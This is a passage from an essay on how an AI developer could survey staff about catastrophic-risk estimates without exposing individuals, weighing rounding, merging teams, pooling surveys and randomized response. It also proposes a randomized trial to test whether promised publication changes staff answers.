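A minimum group size would not fix this on its own. If the developer publishes exact averages, the same subtraction exposes someone who leaves a team of 25. The developer would also have to withhold a second group's result whenever it hides a small team's, because readers could otherwise work out the hidden average. If a department of 48 averages 5% and the 40 people outside the hidden team average 4%, the hidden eight must average 10%.

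Rounding protects privacy better in larger groups. If averages are rounded to the nearest whole percentage point, the possible answers for someone who leaves a team of *n* people span 2*n* − 1 points. For the team of eight, the 38% could be anything from 30.5% to 45.5%, which gives little privacy. For a team of 25, the range would be 49 points wide.

Both remedies hide real information:

- **Merging teams.** Suppose eight people who tested a new model raise their average from 2% to 20%. If the developer merges them with 17 colleagues who stay at 2%, readers see an average of about 7.8% and can't tell whether everyone is slightly more worried or a few people are much more worried.
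- **Coarser rounding.** Rounding to the nearest five points would widen the range for the team of eight to 75 points. But a rise from 8% to 12% would disappear, because both round to 10%, and every average below 2.5% would become zero. Most estimates for current models would probably be that low.

Pooling two surveys before publishing gives less protection than it seems to. In the example, the first pair of surveys contains 15 answers adding up to 122, and the next pair contains 14 adding up to 84, so the difference is still 38. Pooling roughly doubles the uncertainty from rounding, and more people will have joined or left between publications, so subtraction is more likely to yield only a combined figure for several people. Pooling also delays results. If everyone's estimate rose from 2% to 10% between two quarterly surveys, readers would see 6%, and they would get the first survey's findings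 three months late.

For yes-or-no questions, respondents could hide their answers even from the outside body. Suppose the question is whether the official rating is too low. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 400 of 1,000 people think the rating is too low, all 400 and about half of the other 600 will say yes, for a total of about 700. From that total, readers can estimate that 40% think the rating is too low, give or take about five points. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was sincere. The method is useless for a team of eight, because chance in so few coin tosses would make the estimate too unreliable.

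Anonymity also conflicts with the check on selective hiring, which compares the whole staff with the people who answered last time. If a company loses 100 researchers in a year, the comparison reveals only their average view, but in a small team it reveals the views of whoever left. The developer should therefore publish the comparison only for the whole company, and publish team results only in broad bands for groups of at least about 25.

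### Testing whether publication changes the answers

A developer could run a randomized trial to find out how its own staff react to publication. The outside body would tell half the staff that the company will publish the distribution of their group's answers, and the other half that only a few named executives will see their answers, unless the law requires wider disclosure. Both statements would have to be true, so the company would have to publish the first group's results even if they were alarming. Keeping the second group's results private carries the legal risk of an undisclosed survey, which lawyers would need to accept beforehand.

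The main comparisons would be:

- **Level.** Does the group expecting publication give lower estimates? That would suggest loyalty to the company or fear of bad headlines.
- **Spread.** Answers closer together would suggest conformity, and answers further apart would suggest exaggeration.
- **Effort.** The outside body could record how long people take, whether they open the test results, and whether their answers fit together. Someone who gives a higher probability of catastrophe by 2030 than by 2040 hasn't been careful.
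- **Participation.** If worried people decline to answer when they expect publication, the remaining answers will look more reassuring even though nobody has changed theirs.

Question 5 would eventually show which group forecast better, although a single question couldn't separate skill from luck.

Researchers on the same team might talk and discover that they had received different promises. Assigning whole teams to one promise or the other would reduce this problem but make the trial less sensitive. Suppose 400 people in each group answer, and 30% of the private group think the official rating is too low. Assigning people individually would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points. With teams of ten whose members' views have a correlation of 0.1, assigning whole teams would mean that the difference had to be about 12 or 13 points for the trial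 to have the same chance of detecting it. A trial at one company could therefore miss a moderate effect, so it would be better for several developers to run the same trial and combine their results.

The trial would measure only once how expecting publication affects staff's answers. It couldn't show how they would answer after a newspaper had quoted the highest estimate or a manager had complained about the result. Repeating the trial after the first publication would begin to show that, if the company was still willing to ask its staff.
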